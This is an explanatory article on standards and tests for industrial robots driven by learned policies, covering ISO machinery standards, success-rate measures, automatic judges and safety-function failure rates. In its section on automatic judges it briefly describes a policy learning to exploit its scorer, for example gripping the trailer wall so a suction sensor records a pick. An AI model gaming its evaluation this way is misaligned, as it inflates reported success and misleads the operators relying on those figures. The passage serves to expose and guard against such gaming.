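# Verifiable performance standards for adaptive industrial robots

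## Learning robots and the machinery standards they inherit

An industrial robot is a programmable machine arm that factories use for welding, painting, assembly, packing and similar work. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an explainer from the American National Standards Institute, defines it as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator that moves along three or more axes. Industrial robots go back to the Unimate, which George Devol described in a 1954 patent application and General Motors began using in a die-casting plant in the early 1960s. The Unimate stored a list of digital commands and carried them out step by step, as most industrial robots still do. Some manufacturers are now replacing these commands with a neural network, which makes it much harder to show that the robot is safe and does its job.

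### The fenced cell and what replaces it

A conventional robot stands in a cell. A fixture or feeder presents each part in a known position, so the program does not have to locate it. A fence keeps people out, and an interlock on its gate prevents the arm from running until the gate is closed and triggers a stop if the gate opens while the arm is moving. An engineer can check this arrangement in advance because the arm's path is in the program, the parts match a drawing, and nobody is inside the fence during normal production.

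A learned policy replaces the written program. It is a control program, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than hand-written rules. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a learned policy that takes camera images and a written instruction ("put the small boxes on the left belt") and outputs robot movements. Nobody can write a separate rule for every dented box and half-empty bag, but a policy trained on enough examples may handle items its developers never saw. The drawback is that nobody can look up what the arm will do with a given bag, because it was never written down.

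*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) sorts robot control into five levels. The first is fixed trajectories, the second is programs that adjust a few parameters from sensor readings, and the third is solutions tailored to one problem on one set of hardware. The fourth, where most VLAs belong, is broadly pretrained models that need only modest tuning for a new task. The fifth, which no robot has reached yet, is learning new tasks from an instruction or a demonstration alone. Kube and colleagues scored 324 pretrained models against 149 criteria for industrial use, with a language model helping to make the 48,276 judgements. They found industrial maturity "limited and uneven", with even the best models meeting only a fraction of the criteria. These scores measure how much of the list of criteria the models cover, not how often they fail.

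From here on, the running example is an arm on a mobile base that unloads mixed parcels in a warehouse where people walk. It lifts parcels of up to 20 kg, has a target of 500 parcels an hour and drives at up to 1 metre per second. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe an actual product.

Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots have unloaded more than 50 million boxes at customers' sites and now handle about 800,000 a week, according to company figures in Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). Evertiq's *Ambi, Pickle deliver integrated physical AI solution for logistics* (2026) describes a deployment in which one company's robots unload the trailers and another's stack the packages. Box counts are good evidence that the machines do useful work, but they don't show how many near misses there were or how often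 a person had to climb into the trailer and help.

### Three kinds of adaptation

People call robots "adaptive" for different reasons, and those differences determine how long a test result stays valid. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, make a basic distinction between training and execution. Training changes the policy's parameters, which are the numbers inside its network. During execution the parameters stay fixed, but new camera images can still change the robot's next action.

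A *frozen* policy responds to what it sees but does not learn from it. The parcel robot may grasp two similar boxes differently because one lies in shadow, but the rule that turns images into movements stays the same, so Monday's tests are still relevant on Friday. However, Gao and colleagues point out that a robot can store records or skills and reuse them later without changing its parameters. A policy with that sort of memory is frozen only in a weak sense, so anyone relying on the term should check whether the policy has such memory.

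A *periodically retrained* policy changes in steps. The developer collects records from the robots, trains new parameters, tests the candidate and releases it. *Safety of machinery* (2021), a short technical report on machine learning from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes a commercial example. A laser cutting machine uses more than 2,500 suction cups and 180 pins to lift freshly cut parts out of a metal sheet. If a part sticks, the machine tries again in another way. Each failure followed by a success produces data, which a central system compares across many machines. What is learned can then be sent to every machine of the same type.

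A policy that *learns in use* has no such clean steps, because learning continues while the robots work. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) treats deployment as a source of continual improvement rather than the end of training. A fleet of robots carries out tasks on its own, and its experience feeds back into a shared VLA. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports a similar scheme with 96 robots. Robots on the same task share a policy, but they may be running different versions of it at any moment. In the experiments, operators still labelled each outcome as a success or failure and reset the scene. The mixture of versions complicates testing, because a test result applies only to the version tested and other robots in the fleet may be running another.

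Any estimate of how common each kind is in industry in 2026 is partly a guess, because vendors publish how many boxes they have moved and customers they have signed, but seldom how often they change the policy. Most likely, frozen policies dominate, developers replace them from time to time through software updates, and learning in use remains mostly a research activity. Kube and colleagues list robust online adaptation among the capabilities that a robot still needs to reach the top of their ladder. *Learning While Deploying* describes improving a VLA from fleet experience at scale without losing its generality as an open problem. Updates from pooled machine data, however, were already a commercial product when ISO described the laser cutter in 2021.

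### Safety, task performance and reliability

A robot that "works" may be safe, reliable or good at its task, and it can have any one of these properties without the others. *Safety of machinery* (2024), ISO's draft of the next edition of ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine risk, provides official definitions for the first two. *Harm* is physical injury or damage to health, and a *hazard* is a potential source of harm. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a frequent bruise and a rare crushed hand may both call for action. Safety, on this account, is a matter of getting risk low enough. *Reliability* is the ability to perform a required function under specified conditions, for a given period, without failing. *Task performance* is how well the robot does its work, measured for example by parcels handled per hour or the share of parcels damaged.

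A parcel robot that stops whenever its scanner detects anything moving within 10 metres (an illustrative figure) is safe, but it is useless in a busy warehouse because it stands still all day. Without the scanner, and with its base driving at full speed, the same robot may meet its target of 500 parcels an hour (also illustrative) for weeks, but it is dangerous the whole time, whether or not anybody steps in front of it. A third robot stops properly for people and meets its target, so it is safe and productive, but it is unreliable because its vacuum pump breaks down every other day.

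Reliability is part of both performance and safety, depending on the function concerned. If the gripper fails, it delays work in the warehouse, but if the scanner that detects people fails, someone may be seriously injured. Engineers therefore set very different reliability targets for the two components.

ISO 12100 defines safety more narrowly than everyday speech does, covering harm to people but not damage to property. Crushing a parcel is therefore a performance problem, while dropping one on a worker is a safety problem, although the gripper may slip in the same way. Measures that improve safety or performance can also worsen the other. For example, a longer stopping distance protects people but slows the unloading. Gao and colleagues note a less obvious conflict over human help, where fewer interventions save money but withholding help that the robot needs can undermine both safety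 and the task.

### Verification, validation and certification

These three words have separate meanings, though product announcements often use them as synonyms. Electropedia's *verification* (2024), an entry in the official vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines verification as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a system fulfils its specified requirements. Electropedia's *validation* (2024) defines validation as the same kind of confirmation, but for the requirements of a specific intended use. A system can therefore pass verification and still fail validation if its specification does not suit that use.

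Suppose the specification for the parcel robot requires the gripper to hold a rigid 20 kg box for 30 seconds (the numbers are again illustrative). A laboratory verifies this by hanging the box on the gripper, timing it and recording a pass. The robot then goes to a warehouse where a third of the goods arrive in soft plastic bags, and it drops them. The verification was sound, but the robot would have failed validation, which tests it under conditions of use. Those conditions may be real or simulated, which matters for learned policies because developers do much of their testing in simulation. Learned policies are also harder to verify, because verification needs a specified requirement and "pick up whatever is in the trailer" barely specifies one.

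ISO's *conformity assessment* describes certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. A certificate covers only the requirements it specifies. One for the parcel robot's emergency stop is worth having, but a buyer can infer nothing from it about parcels per hour or how the policy behaves with plastic bags.

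### What a standard is, and how machinery standards fit together

ISO's *Consumers and Standards* formally defines a standard as a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Experts establish it by consensus, and a recognised body approves it. Consensus means that no important party maintains its opposition on a substantial issue; it does not require unanimity. Standards are voluntary, but a standard becomes binding where a law based on it applies or when a buyer writes it into a contract.

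Machinery standards form a hierarchy of three types, which ANSI's *ISO Type A-B-C Structure for Machinery Standards* lays out:

| Type | Covers | Examples | On the parcel robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Concepts and methods for all machinery | ISO 12100 | Risk assessment of the whole machine |
| B | One safety aspect, or one kind of safeguard, across many machines | ISO 13849-1 (safety controls), ISO 13850 (emergency stop) | The controls that stop arm and base when a person comes near |
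| C | One machine or group of machines | ISO 10218 (industrial robots), ISO 3691-4 (driverless trucks) | The arm; the base |

When a type-C standard deviates from a type-A or type-B standard, the type-C standard takes precedence. This lets a committee that knows one kind of machine overrule the general text. If no type-C standard covers a hazard, the designer relies on the general method.

That method, set out in ISO 12100, has a fixed order. The designer first determines the limits of the machine: what it is for, how much space it moves in, and how long its parts last. The designer then identifies the hazards within those limits, estimates the risk from each, and decides whether to reduce it further. To reduce a risk, the designer first tries to remove the hazard by design (with a slower arm, for example), then adds guards or protective devices, and relies on warnings and instructions only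 for the risk that remains.

The current edition of EN ISO 12100 dates from 2010. CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage* reports that a second draft of its replacement failed in a vote, amid a dispute over, among other things, whether the text may use the term "tolerable risk", which European machinery law does not recognise. DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the German listing of a further draft from July 2026, gave 14 September as the deadline for public comments. Under the 2024 draft, designers would also consider the evolving behaviour of artificial intelligence when identifying hazards.

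Until a new edition arrives, ISO's most direct guidance on learning machines is its 2021 technical report. One of its examples is a laser cutter that learns from its whole fleet. The report concludes that the learning adds no hazard, because guards keep people away from the cutting table whatever the machine does there. It reaches the same conclusion about a packaging robot that learns how to load boxes of random sizes onto a pallet. A learned policy behind a fence is therefore mainly a question of performance rather than safety.

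The conclusion is different for an automated guided vehicle, a driverless truck that carries goods around a plant. Without AI, it follows set routes that are mostly separate from people, but with AI it chooses its own route and speed and passes through areas where people turn up at random. Collision is the hazard in both cases, but the risk can be greater with AI because the vehicle may go faster, accelerate harder, turn suddenly or enter gaps that are too narrow. Guards no longer help much, so designers have to rely on sensors that detect people and slow, stop or reroute the vehicle, on detection zones that adjust to its speed, and on a speed limit low enough that contact does no harm.

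ISO concludes that the existing method of ISO 12100 can deal completely with the risks that AI brings to machinery, but its report leaves out the two hard cases. These are AI designed to act beyond specified limits and AI inside the safety system itself, such as a learned person detector. For the remaining cases, the conclusion is sensible but conditional. The method works as long as the manufacturer can state boundaries for the machine and something other than the learned policy enforces them.

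The parcel robot also fits poorly into the hierarchy for a more ordinary reason, which is that its arm is mounted on a moving base. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part of ISO 10218 on robot cells and applications, excludes the hazards of mobility when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform or a driverless truck. The designer therefore needs another standard for the base, most obviously ISO 3691-4, and has to use the general method to identify the hazards the two machines create together. For example, if the base brakes hard for a pedestrian while the arm is fully extended with 20 kg in the gripper (still an illustrative load), the sudden stop may throw the parcel at someone else.

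## What a verifiable performance claim must state

A performance claim can be checked only if it states the task, the operating conditions, the measure, the confidence the evidence supports, and who or what judges success. If the maker of the parcel robot promises a warehouse only that the robot "picks parcels with 99% success", nobody can check the promise, because almost any test result is compatible with it.

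### Repairing "99% success"

The claim must state the *task* because "picks" could mean that the gripper lifts a parcel off the pile or that the parcel reaches the belt. A robot that grabs two bags at once and crushes one succeeds under the first definition but fails under the second. The maker might therefore specify that the robot moves one parcel at a time from the trailer to the belt, undamaged, within 10 seconds (again an illustrative figure).

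The *operating conditions* matter because a success rate is an average over the conditions the robot encountered. If a robot succeeds with 99% of boxes but only 70% of plastic bags, its overall success rate is 98% in a warehouse where bags make up 3% of the parcels and 89% where they make up a third.

The *measure* specifies what the 99% is a percentage of, such as attempts or parcels. A robot that succeeds in 80% of its attempts and can try each parcel up to three times will move 99.2% of the parcels if the attempts are independent, and its maker could advertise either number. Attempts are seldom independent, since a bag that slipped once will probably slip again.

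A performance claim must state the number of trials and a lower confidence bound on the true success rate. Tests with 99 successes in 100 trials and 9,900 in 10,000 both show a 99% success rate, but chance can affect the result of the smaller test much more.

Finally, the success rate depends on the *judge*. A vacuum sensor in the gripper detects that something is attached, and a barcode scanner on the belt detects that a parcel has arrived, but only a person or a good camera system will notice that the box is crushed.

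The repaired promise, which a test could prove wrong, might read: "When unloading trailers at Dock 4 that hold boxes and plastic bags of up to 20 kg, with bags making up at most a third of the load, policy version 3.2 places at least 99% of parcels on the belt at the first attempt, one at a time, undamaged and within 10 seconds. We have 95% confidence in this figure, based on 5,000 parcels in randomly chosen trailers, each inspected by the warehouse's own staff."

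### From success rate to parcels per hour

A warehouse manager cares more about how many parcels the robot moves and how often somebody has to help it than about its success rate. *Success rate* is the share of attempts that succeed, and *throughput* is the number of tasks completed per hour. *Mean time between interventions* is operating time divided by the number of times a person had to help, reset or take over. *Availability* is the share of scheduled time when the robot can work.

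The first of these converts into the others if every failure needs a person. Call the cycle time *c*, the probability of failure per cycle *p*, and the time a rescue takes *r*. The robot then runs for *c*/*p* on average between interventions, and its availability is *c*/(*c* + *pr*). With one 10-second cycle after another (360 an hour) and two minutes per rescue, the results are:

| Success rate | Failures per running hour | Running time between failures | Availability | Parcels per clock hour |
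|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 18 | 3.3 minutes | 62.5% | 214 |
| 99% | 3.6 | 17 minutes | 89% | 318 |
| 99.9% | 0.36 | 2.8 hours | 99% | 355 |

At a 95% success rate, each hour of running requires 36 minutes of rescues, so one attendant could look after at most two such robots. Raising the rate to 99.9% cuts rescues to a fiftieth and increases throughput by two thirds. A robot that recovers from its own mistakes can get much of the same benefit without a better success rate. If it fails in 5% of cycles but needs help with only one failure in five, its availability is 89%, the same as for a robot that succeeds in 99% of cycles.

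These measures need exact definitions too. *Habilis-β* (Tommoro Robotics, 2026) proposes judging robots by tasks per hour and mean time between interventions over a continuous run, typically of one hour, instead of by single attempts from a carefully prepared start. An intervention occurs when the robot exceeds the task's time limit or, on real robots, when the operator aborts. The mean time between interventions is the length of the whole run divided by the number of interventions, so if the clock keeps running during rescues, slower rescues make the robot look more reliable. The 95% robot in the table would score 5.3 minutes with two-minute rescues and 13.3 minutes with ten-minute rescues, although it fails just as often per cycle.

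One measure can also improve while another worsens. In the company's simulations, training the policy to move faster when it was not handling anything delicate raised throughput from 250.5 to 572.6 tasks an hour. The success rate barely changed (76.8% against 78.5%), but the mean time between interventions fell from 72.4 to 39.2 seconds. The faster version seems to have needed slightly less help per completed task, about one intervention for every six tasks instead of one for every five, though this is a rough estimate because it divides averages over three different tasks. Whether the faster robot is "less reliable" depends on whether the buyer measures interventions per hour or per task.

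### What existing performance standards measure

ISO's *Manipulating industrial robots* (1998), better known as ISO 9283, is the classic performance standard for robot arms and concerns how precisely they move. In the basic test, the arm travels repeatedly to set points inside a cube in its workspace, at full speed and with its full rated load, while a calibrated instrument records where it stops. *Accuracy* is the distance between the commanded position and the average position reached. *Repeatability* describes how tightly the positions cluster, and equals their mean distance from the centre of the cluster plus three standard deviations. An arm that always stops 5 mm to the left of its target is repeatable but inaccurate.

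ISO 9283 is a good model of a checkable claim. It requires the temperature to stay within 2 °C during the test, limits the uncertainty of the measuring instruments to a quarter of the quantity under test, and treats the results as valid only under the manufacturer's stated conditions. But none of the fourteen items in its scope, which include overshoot, drift and cornering, concerns whether the robot has picked anything up. The test also requires an arm that can be commanded to go to a given point. A vision-language-action (VLA) model accepts no such command, so ISO 9283 can test the arm that the VLA moves but not the VLA's choice of where to move it.

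Even the movement test does not work reliably on every new machine. Norton, who chairs the robotics committee (F45) of the standards organisation ASTM International, reports in *Robotics Standards and Performance Measurement* (2025) that the ISO 9283 procedure gave inconsistent results on a humanoid robot. ISO began a periodic review of ISO 9283, published in 1998, in January 2026.

The tests in ISO 18646 are closer to useful work, but the standard is for service robots, a category that excludes manufacturing, packaging and other industrial automation. Its first two parts cover how mobile robots drive, stop and reach a position. The third covers manipulation, with tests of grasp size, grasp strength, slip resistance, and opening hinged and sliding doors. In the grasp-size test, the robot lifts a cylinder, block or ball, carries it to the pose where a drop is most likely, and brings it back.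 The robot passes only if it holds the object in all ten trials. The gripper starts positioned around the object, so the test leaves out finding the object and deciding how to grasp it, which is most of what a learned policy is for. Even a robot that drops one object in twenty would pass 60% of the time. ISO adds that these tests do not verify safety.

The nearest thing to a test of task success comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has developed task boards, panels of parts that a robot has to assemble or take apart. NIST measures speed as completion time and reliability as the probability of grasping a part or completing an operation. It requires a new random placement of the board, parts kit and bin for every trial, which prevents a robot with a learned policy from passing by replaying one memorised movement. The test measures what the robot does,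 not how its software works, so it could be used for learned policies as well as other controllers.

NIST's *Grasping, Manipulation, and Contact Safety Performance of Robotic Systems* lists two proposed ASTM standards based on this work, one for benchmarking assembly and one for recording the test set-up. The second would let users compare results across the robotics community, according to ASTM International's *ASTM Robotics Committee Seeks Participation in Testing Assembly Standards Development*. Both were still drafts in October 2025, when Norton listed two published F45 standards on grasping and manipulation. One of the published standards describes a force-measuring apparatus, and the other describes how to record the configuration of a workpiece for a mobile robot arm.

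None of these published standards specifically measures the task success of a learned policy. The parcel robot's maker could cite ISO 9283 for the arm and borrow NIST's random placement for the trials, but would have to write its own definition of success in unloading a trailer. A shared definition would not make results from different places interchangeable either. Norton cites an experiment in which two laboratories ran the same five learning methods on supposedly identical set-ups and got results that differed by about 20%. The experimenters concluded that absolute scores are meaningless and that each laboratory should rank methods locally. That conclusion is too strong for a buyer, who wants to know how many parcels the robot will move in one particular warehouse, but the 20% difference is a good reason to run the acceptance test there.

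### Writing down the operating conditions

Machinery designers already have to write down conditions when they set the "limits of the machinery" under ISO 12100. These limits include the machine's purpose, space and lifetime, the properties of the materials it handles, its environment, the training of its users and reasonably foreseeable misuse. For the parcel robot, the limits would cover parcel weight and packaging, light and temperature in the trailer, and the possibility that a hurried worker climbs in while the arm is running.

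Makers of self-driving vehicles use a similar concept, the *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to function. It might allow motorways by day and exclude snow. This is more useful than a general description of intended use because the system can be designed to detect when it is leaving the domain and respond, for example by handing over control or stopping. A condition for the parcel robot is therefore useful if the robot can measure it. The robot can weigh a parcel while lifting it and refuse anything over 20 kg, but it can't see how slippery a bag is before touching it.

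Another standard for road vehicles, ISO 21448, deals with systems that cause danger without breaking down, for example because a camera misreads an unusual scene. It sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Dry boxes in a well-lit trailer | A worker hidden behind a stack of parcels |
| **Unknown** | New packaging that happens to cause no trouble | A danger that nobody has thought of yet |

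Developers reduce the known unsafe scenarios by redesigning the system or restricting its use, and they test widely to find unknown ones, which they can then address. ISO 21448 does not apply to industrial robots, but classifying scenarios this way is useful for them too. The same method works for performance if "unsafe" is replaced with "unsuccessful". Safety and performance need separate tables because shiny wrapping that causes a grasp to fail may not endanger anyone nearby.

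### Searching for the edge of the conditions

A maker also has to determine the limits of the conditions its claim covers. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) looked for these limits in simulation. The robot had to pick up an object and place it within 3 cm of a target. Kim varied eight conditions, including the friction between gripper and object, the object's mass (from 50 g to 2 kg), the number of obstacles, and the error in the arm's joint angles, which represents poor calibration.

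Testing evenly across all conditions wastes many runs on cases that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, so Kim tested in two stages. The first spread 20,000 runs evenly over the ranges of conditions, half with a two-finger gripper on one arm and half with a suction gripper on another. Only five conditions varied in the suction gripper runs. The second added 10,000 runs with the two-finger gripper, concentrated where its success rate had been between 30% and 70%. All 30,000 runs took less than 14 hours on one workstation.

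The two-finger gripper succeeded in 33.3% of runs in the first stage and 63.9% in the second. The robot and its program had not changed, only the choice of test cases, which shows how little a success rate means without its conditions. The suction gripper managed 74.3%. For the two-finger gripper, Kim estimated the points at which success crosses 50%:

| Condition | 50% point | 95% confidence interval |
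|---|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | 0.49 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Mass | 0.42 kg | 0.10 to 0.75 kg |
| Joint error | 0.010 radians (about 0.6°) | 0.0004 to 0.020 radians |

The interval for mass is so wide because the effect of mass depends on the other conditions, especially friction. Kim therefore fitted an equation for the friction coefficient μ at which an object of mass *m* (in kg) has an even chance of success:

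μ = (1.469 + 0.419*m*) / (3.691 − 1.400*m*)

A 100 g object needs a friction coefficient of about 0.43. For a 1 kg object, the equation gives 0.82 but Kim's text gives 0.62, so one of them must be wrong. Above roughly 1.4 kg, the required coefficient exceeds 1.2, the highest value in the simulations.

However, the operating constraint Kim suggests, a friction coefficient above 0.49, would admit objects that the robot drops or misses about half the time. A maker who wants to claim 99% success needs the boundary at which success reaches 99%. According to the fitted model behind the equation, no such boundary exists within the tested range, because even the lightest object with the highest friction has only about a 95% chance of success, averaged over the other conditions. The maker would have to restrict those other conditions as well or improve the robot.

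Kim drew this map with a scripted controller, not a learned policy. In a separate set of 68 simulated scenarios, the scripted controller succeeded every time, while all seven VLA entries Kim tested failed every time. One of the seven, a version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 that Kim had fine-tuned, had scored 97.65% on a standard benchmark in another simulator. Kim attributes the failures to differences between the simulators and rules out a fault in the set-up because the scripted controller worked. That doesn't quite follow, because the controller could succeed even if images didn't reach the VLAs correctly or software converted their outputs into the wrong joint movements. The VLAs failed even the easiest scenarios, which looks at least as much like a problem of this kind as a lack of skill. Either way, the benchmark score did not carry over to the new conditions.

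Combining measures into one score can hide failure. The same model picked up no objects but still scored 49 out of 100 on Kim's overall "Confidence Score", because it hit nothing and finished quickly.

### Can anyone list the conditions of an unstructured place?

One might object that this misses the point of adaptive robots. Companies buy them for unstructured settings, where almost by definition nobody can list the conditions. Friction and mass are easy to write down, but a trailer may also contain a leaking bottle, a loose strap, or a box with a photograph of another box printed on it.

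Some evidence supports the objection. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) evaluated two cleaning robots and a library assistant over three years, in increasingly realistic public settings. They found that uniform metrics captured only part of the difficulties that realism brought, and concluded that the procedure for choosing and documenting metrics carries over from one use to another, but a fixed set of metrics does not. They also point out that industrial safety tests include conditions that go unlisted because everybody takes them for granted. The tests assume healthy working adults who know the risks of their workplace, an assumption that doesn't hold in a public park, where there are also children.

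But a performance claim does not require a complete list of conditions. Opinion pollsters can't list everything that might influence a voter, so they question a random sample from a defined population. The maker of the parcel robot can likewise define the population as all trailers arriving at Dock 4 between January and March, and test the robot on a random sample of them. Leaking bottles and loose straps will then appear in the test about as often as in practice, whether or not anyone thought of them. The maker still lists the conditions the robot can check for itself, such as weight, and uses sampling for the rest.

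However, a claim based on sampling covers only the population sampled. If a new customer starts shipping tyres in April, the sample no longer supports the 99% figure. Sampling is also much better at estimating common failures than rare ones, so it works well for parcels per hour and badly for serious injuries. The objection therefore still mostly applies to safety, and designers still need guards or sensors that detect people.

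### Who or what judges success

With 360 cycles an hour, it soon becomes too expensive for a person to inspect every parcel, so developers use automatic judges. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed about 150 of these "verifiers", which they define as anything that takes a robot's behaviour and its context and returns a score. They sort them by where the judgement comes from:

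| Source of the judgement | Example for the parcel robot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person | An inspector looks at each parcel | Slow and expensive |
| A fixed rule | The belt scanner has read the barcode | Only as good as the rule and its sensors |
| A trained model | A vision model watches the video | May fail on unfamiliar cases |
| The policy's own signals | The policy is confident in its grasp | Describes the policy, not the parcel |

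Wan and colleagues judge that, across the four families as a whole, verdicts become less credible as they become easier to obtain, earlier and more frequent. The policy's own confidence takes almost no effort to obtain and is available before the arm moves, but the policy can be wrong even when its confidence is high. The pattern is not a measured correlation, and it has exceptions. A barcode scan takes little effort and is probably more reliable than a tired inspector at establishing whether a parcel has arrived, though it can't show whether the parcel is intact.

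The survey reports that general-purpose vision models have classed a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success, a mistake that people easily avoided. It also describes another automatic judge that was eight percentage points less accurate on computer-generated video of robots than on real recordings of the same tasks, so its accuracy on one kind of video did not establish its accuracy on the other.

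Developers usually report how often an automatic judge agrees with people, but a judge with high agreement can still overstate a robot's success rate. Suppose the parcel robot succeeds with 950 parcels out of 1,000, and the judge passes all 950 successes but also 40 of the 50 failures. The judge agrees with a human inspector on 960 parcels, or 96%, yet it reports a success rate of 99% instead of 95%. Wan and colleagues therefore want developers to report false passes and false failures separately. This is one of nine figures they propose for making a judge checkable, along with the number of independent trials and the agreement between two human labellers.

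A judge needs even more scrutiny if the developer also uses it to train the policy. Training then favours whatever earns a high score, even when the score is wrong. For example, if the vacuum sensor counts a pick whenever suction holds, the policy may learn to grip the trailer wall. Wan and colleagues suggest scoring the policy before and after training with a panel of other judges not used in training, and reporting how much of the improvement the panel confirms. They found no shared robotics benchmark that measures how easily policies can exploit a judge in this way.

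A sensible arrangement for the warehouse is to have the scanner count every parcel and a person inspect a random one in fifty, including those the scanner missed. At 360 cycles an hour, that is about seven inspections an hour. The inspections show how often the scanner is wrong in each direction, so the warehouse can correct the robot's success rate.

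## Safety functions and their failure rates

A 99% success rate is far too low for the scanner that stops the parcel robot's arm when somebody walks into the trailer. If workers walk in ten times a day, a scanner that misses one person in a hundred would miss somebody every ten days on average. Engineers therefore rate protective equipment by how often it fails dangerously per hour, separately for each *safety function*. A safety function is a machine function whose failure would immediately increase the risk of injury, such as stopping the arm when a person comes near or limiting its speed while a technician works beside it.

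### From worn contacts to a Performance Level

ISO 13849-1, the type-B standard on safety controls, gives each safety function a *Performance Level* (PL) from a to e, with e the most reliable. The designer first works out which level the function needs by asking how serious the injury could be, how often people enter the danger zone, and whether they could get out of the way. The required level ranges from PL a, for minor injuries, rare visits and easy escape, to PL e, for serious injuries, frequent visits and little chance of escape.

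The number behind the rating is the *PFHD*, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it could leave the robot running when it should stop. If the scanner goes dead and the robot stops as a result, the failure is safe and costs only parcels. A parallel standard, IEC 62061, expresses the same probabilities as *safety integrity levels* (SIL):

| PL | PFHD | SIL | Machines running non-stop per dangerous failure a year |
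|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | 1 to 11 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 11 to 38 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 38 to 114 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 114 to 1,140 |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | 3 | more than 1,140 |

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains that four properties of the equipment determine the PFHD. A contactor, the heavy electrical switch that cuts power to the arm's motors, can illustrate all four.

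The *mean time to dangerous failure* comes from wear tests. Suppose that a tenth of contactors of a certain type have failed dangerously after a million operations, and that the parcel robot stops 25 times an hour for 4,000 hours a year (all illustrative figures). The contactor then switches 100,000 times a year, and its mean time to dangerous failure is 1,000,000 / (0.1 × 100,000) = 100 years. This figure is equivalent to a failure rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which puts a single contactor at PL c. It is not the contactor's service life. Under the standard, the owner should replace the contactor after ten years, when a tenth of such contactors will have failed dangerously.

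The *category* describes the architecture. In categories B and 1, one fault can disable the function. Category 2 adds an automatic test at intervals. In category 3, no single fault disables the function, usually because there are two channels. For example, either of two contactors in series can cut the power. Category 4 also requires the system to detect a fault before another can disable the function, or to keep working with several faults at once.

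*Diagnostic coverage* is the share of dangerous failures that automatic checks detect, and the top grade is 99% or more. A contactor, for example, fails dangerously when its contacts weld together. The controller can detect this by checking an auxiliary contact, mechanically linked to the main ones, after every stop, and can block a restart if it shows a weld. Without this check, a first weld would go unnoticed and a second would leave the robot with no way to stop.

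Duplicated channels are still vulnerable to *common-cause failure*, such as a power surge that welds both contactors. Designers score their precautions, such as separate cables or different technologies for the two channels, on a checklist and need at least 65 points out of 100. The simplified method in ISO 13849-1 then assumes that 2% of dangerous failures affect both channels. For the pair of contactors, that gives 2% of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The second contactor raises the rating from PL c to PL e, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from common causes.

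### Adding up an emergency stop

A safety function is a chain, and the failure rates of its links add up. Something detects the danger, something evaluates the signal, and something reacts. Ding and colleagues, who work at Siemens, cite a company example of an emergency stop that cuts the power:

| Link | Equipment | PFHD by ISO 13849-1 | PFHD by IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency-stop button | 0.906 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.119 × 10⁻⁹ |
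| Evaluation | Safety controller | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | Two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 12.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The total failure rate calculated under ISO 13849-1 is well within PL e, and the IEC 62061 calculation gives SIL 3. About 15,500 such systems running non-stop would together average one dangerous failure a year. The controller accounts for two thirds of the total, with 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour from its processor and safety communication, 1 × 10⁻⁹ from its input module and 2 × 10⁻⁹ from its output module. The contactors' calculated failure rate is five times higher under IEC 62061, probably because Siemens assumed in that calculation that 10% of failures affect both contactors.

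These figures don't apply to other machines. People seldom press an emergency stop, whereas the parcel robot's contactors switch 25 times an hour and so wear out sooner. If its scanner has a PFHD of 8 × 10⁻⁸ (an illustrative value), the chain's total is 8 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.5 × 10⁻⁸ + 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ = 1.08 × 10⁻⁷. This puts the chain at PL d, although each link's PFHD is low enough for PL e.

The sum also covers only random hardware failures. ISO 13849-1 doesn't assign a failure rate to mistakes in the controller's program. Instead, it has rules for how engineers must specify, write and test safety software, and a function whose software breaks these rules gets no PL, however low its PFHD. The sum also depends on the assumption that cutting the power makes the machine safe, which is false for a robot that balances on two legs.

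### What ISO 10218 changed in 2025

ISO 13849-1 explains how to rate a safety function. ISO 10218, the type-C standard for industrial robots, specifies which safety functions a robot must have and what rating each must achieve. Its 2025 edition took nearly eight years, and one aim was to make functional safety requirements "explicit rather than implied", according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

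*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the old and new editions clause by clause. The 2011 edition had one general requirement, PL d, for the safety controls of every robot. The new one has a binding annex that lists the safety functions, what triggers each, and what must happen as a result. It adds functions such as limits on stopping time and stopping distance, and a monitored standstill, in which the controller checks that the arm stays still. Manufacturers must also state each function's PL, PFHD, diagnostic coverage and response time in the handbook. The company that installs the parcel robot therefore gets the numbers it needs for calculations like the one above.

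The required level now depends on the robot's class. Class I robots have an arm that weighs at most 10 kg, exert at most 50 newtons and move at no more than 250 mm per second. They need only PL b (SIL 1). All others are Class II and need PL d (SIL 2). An arm that lifts 20 kg parcels is in Class II.

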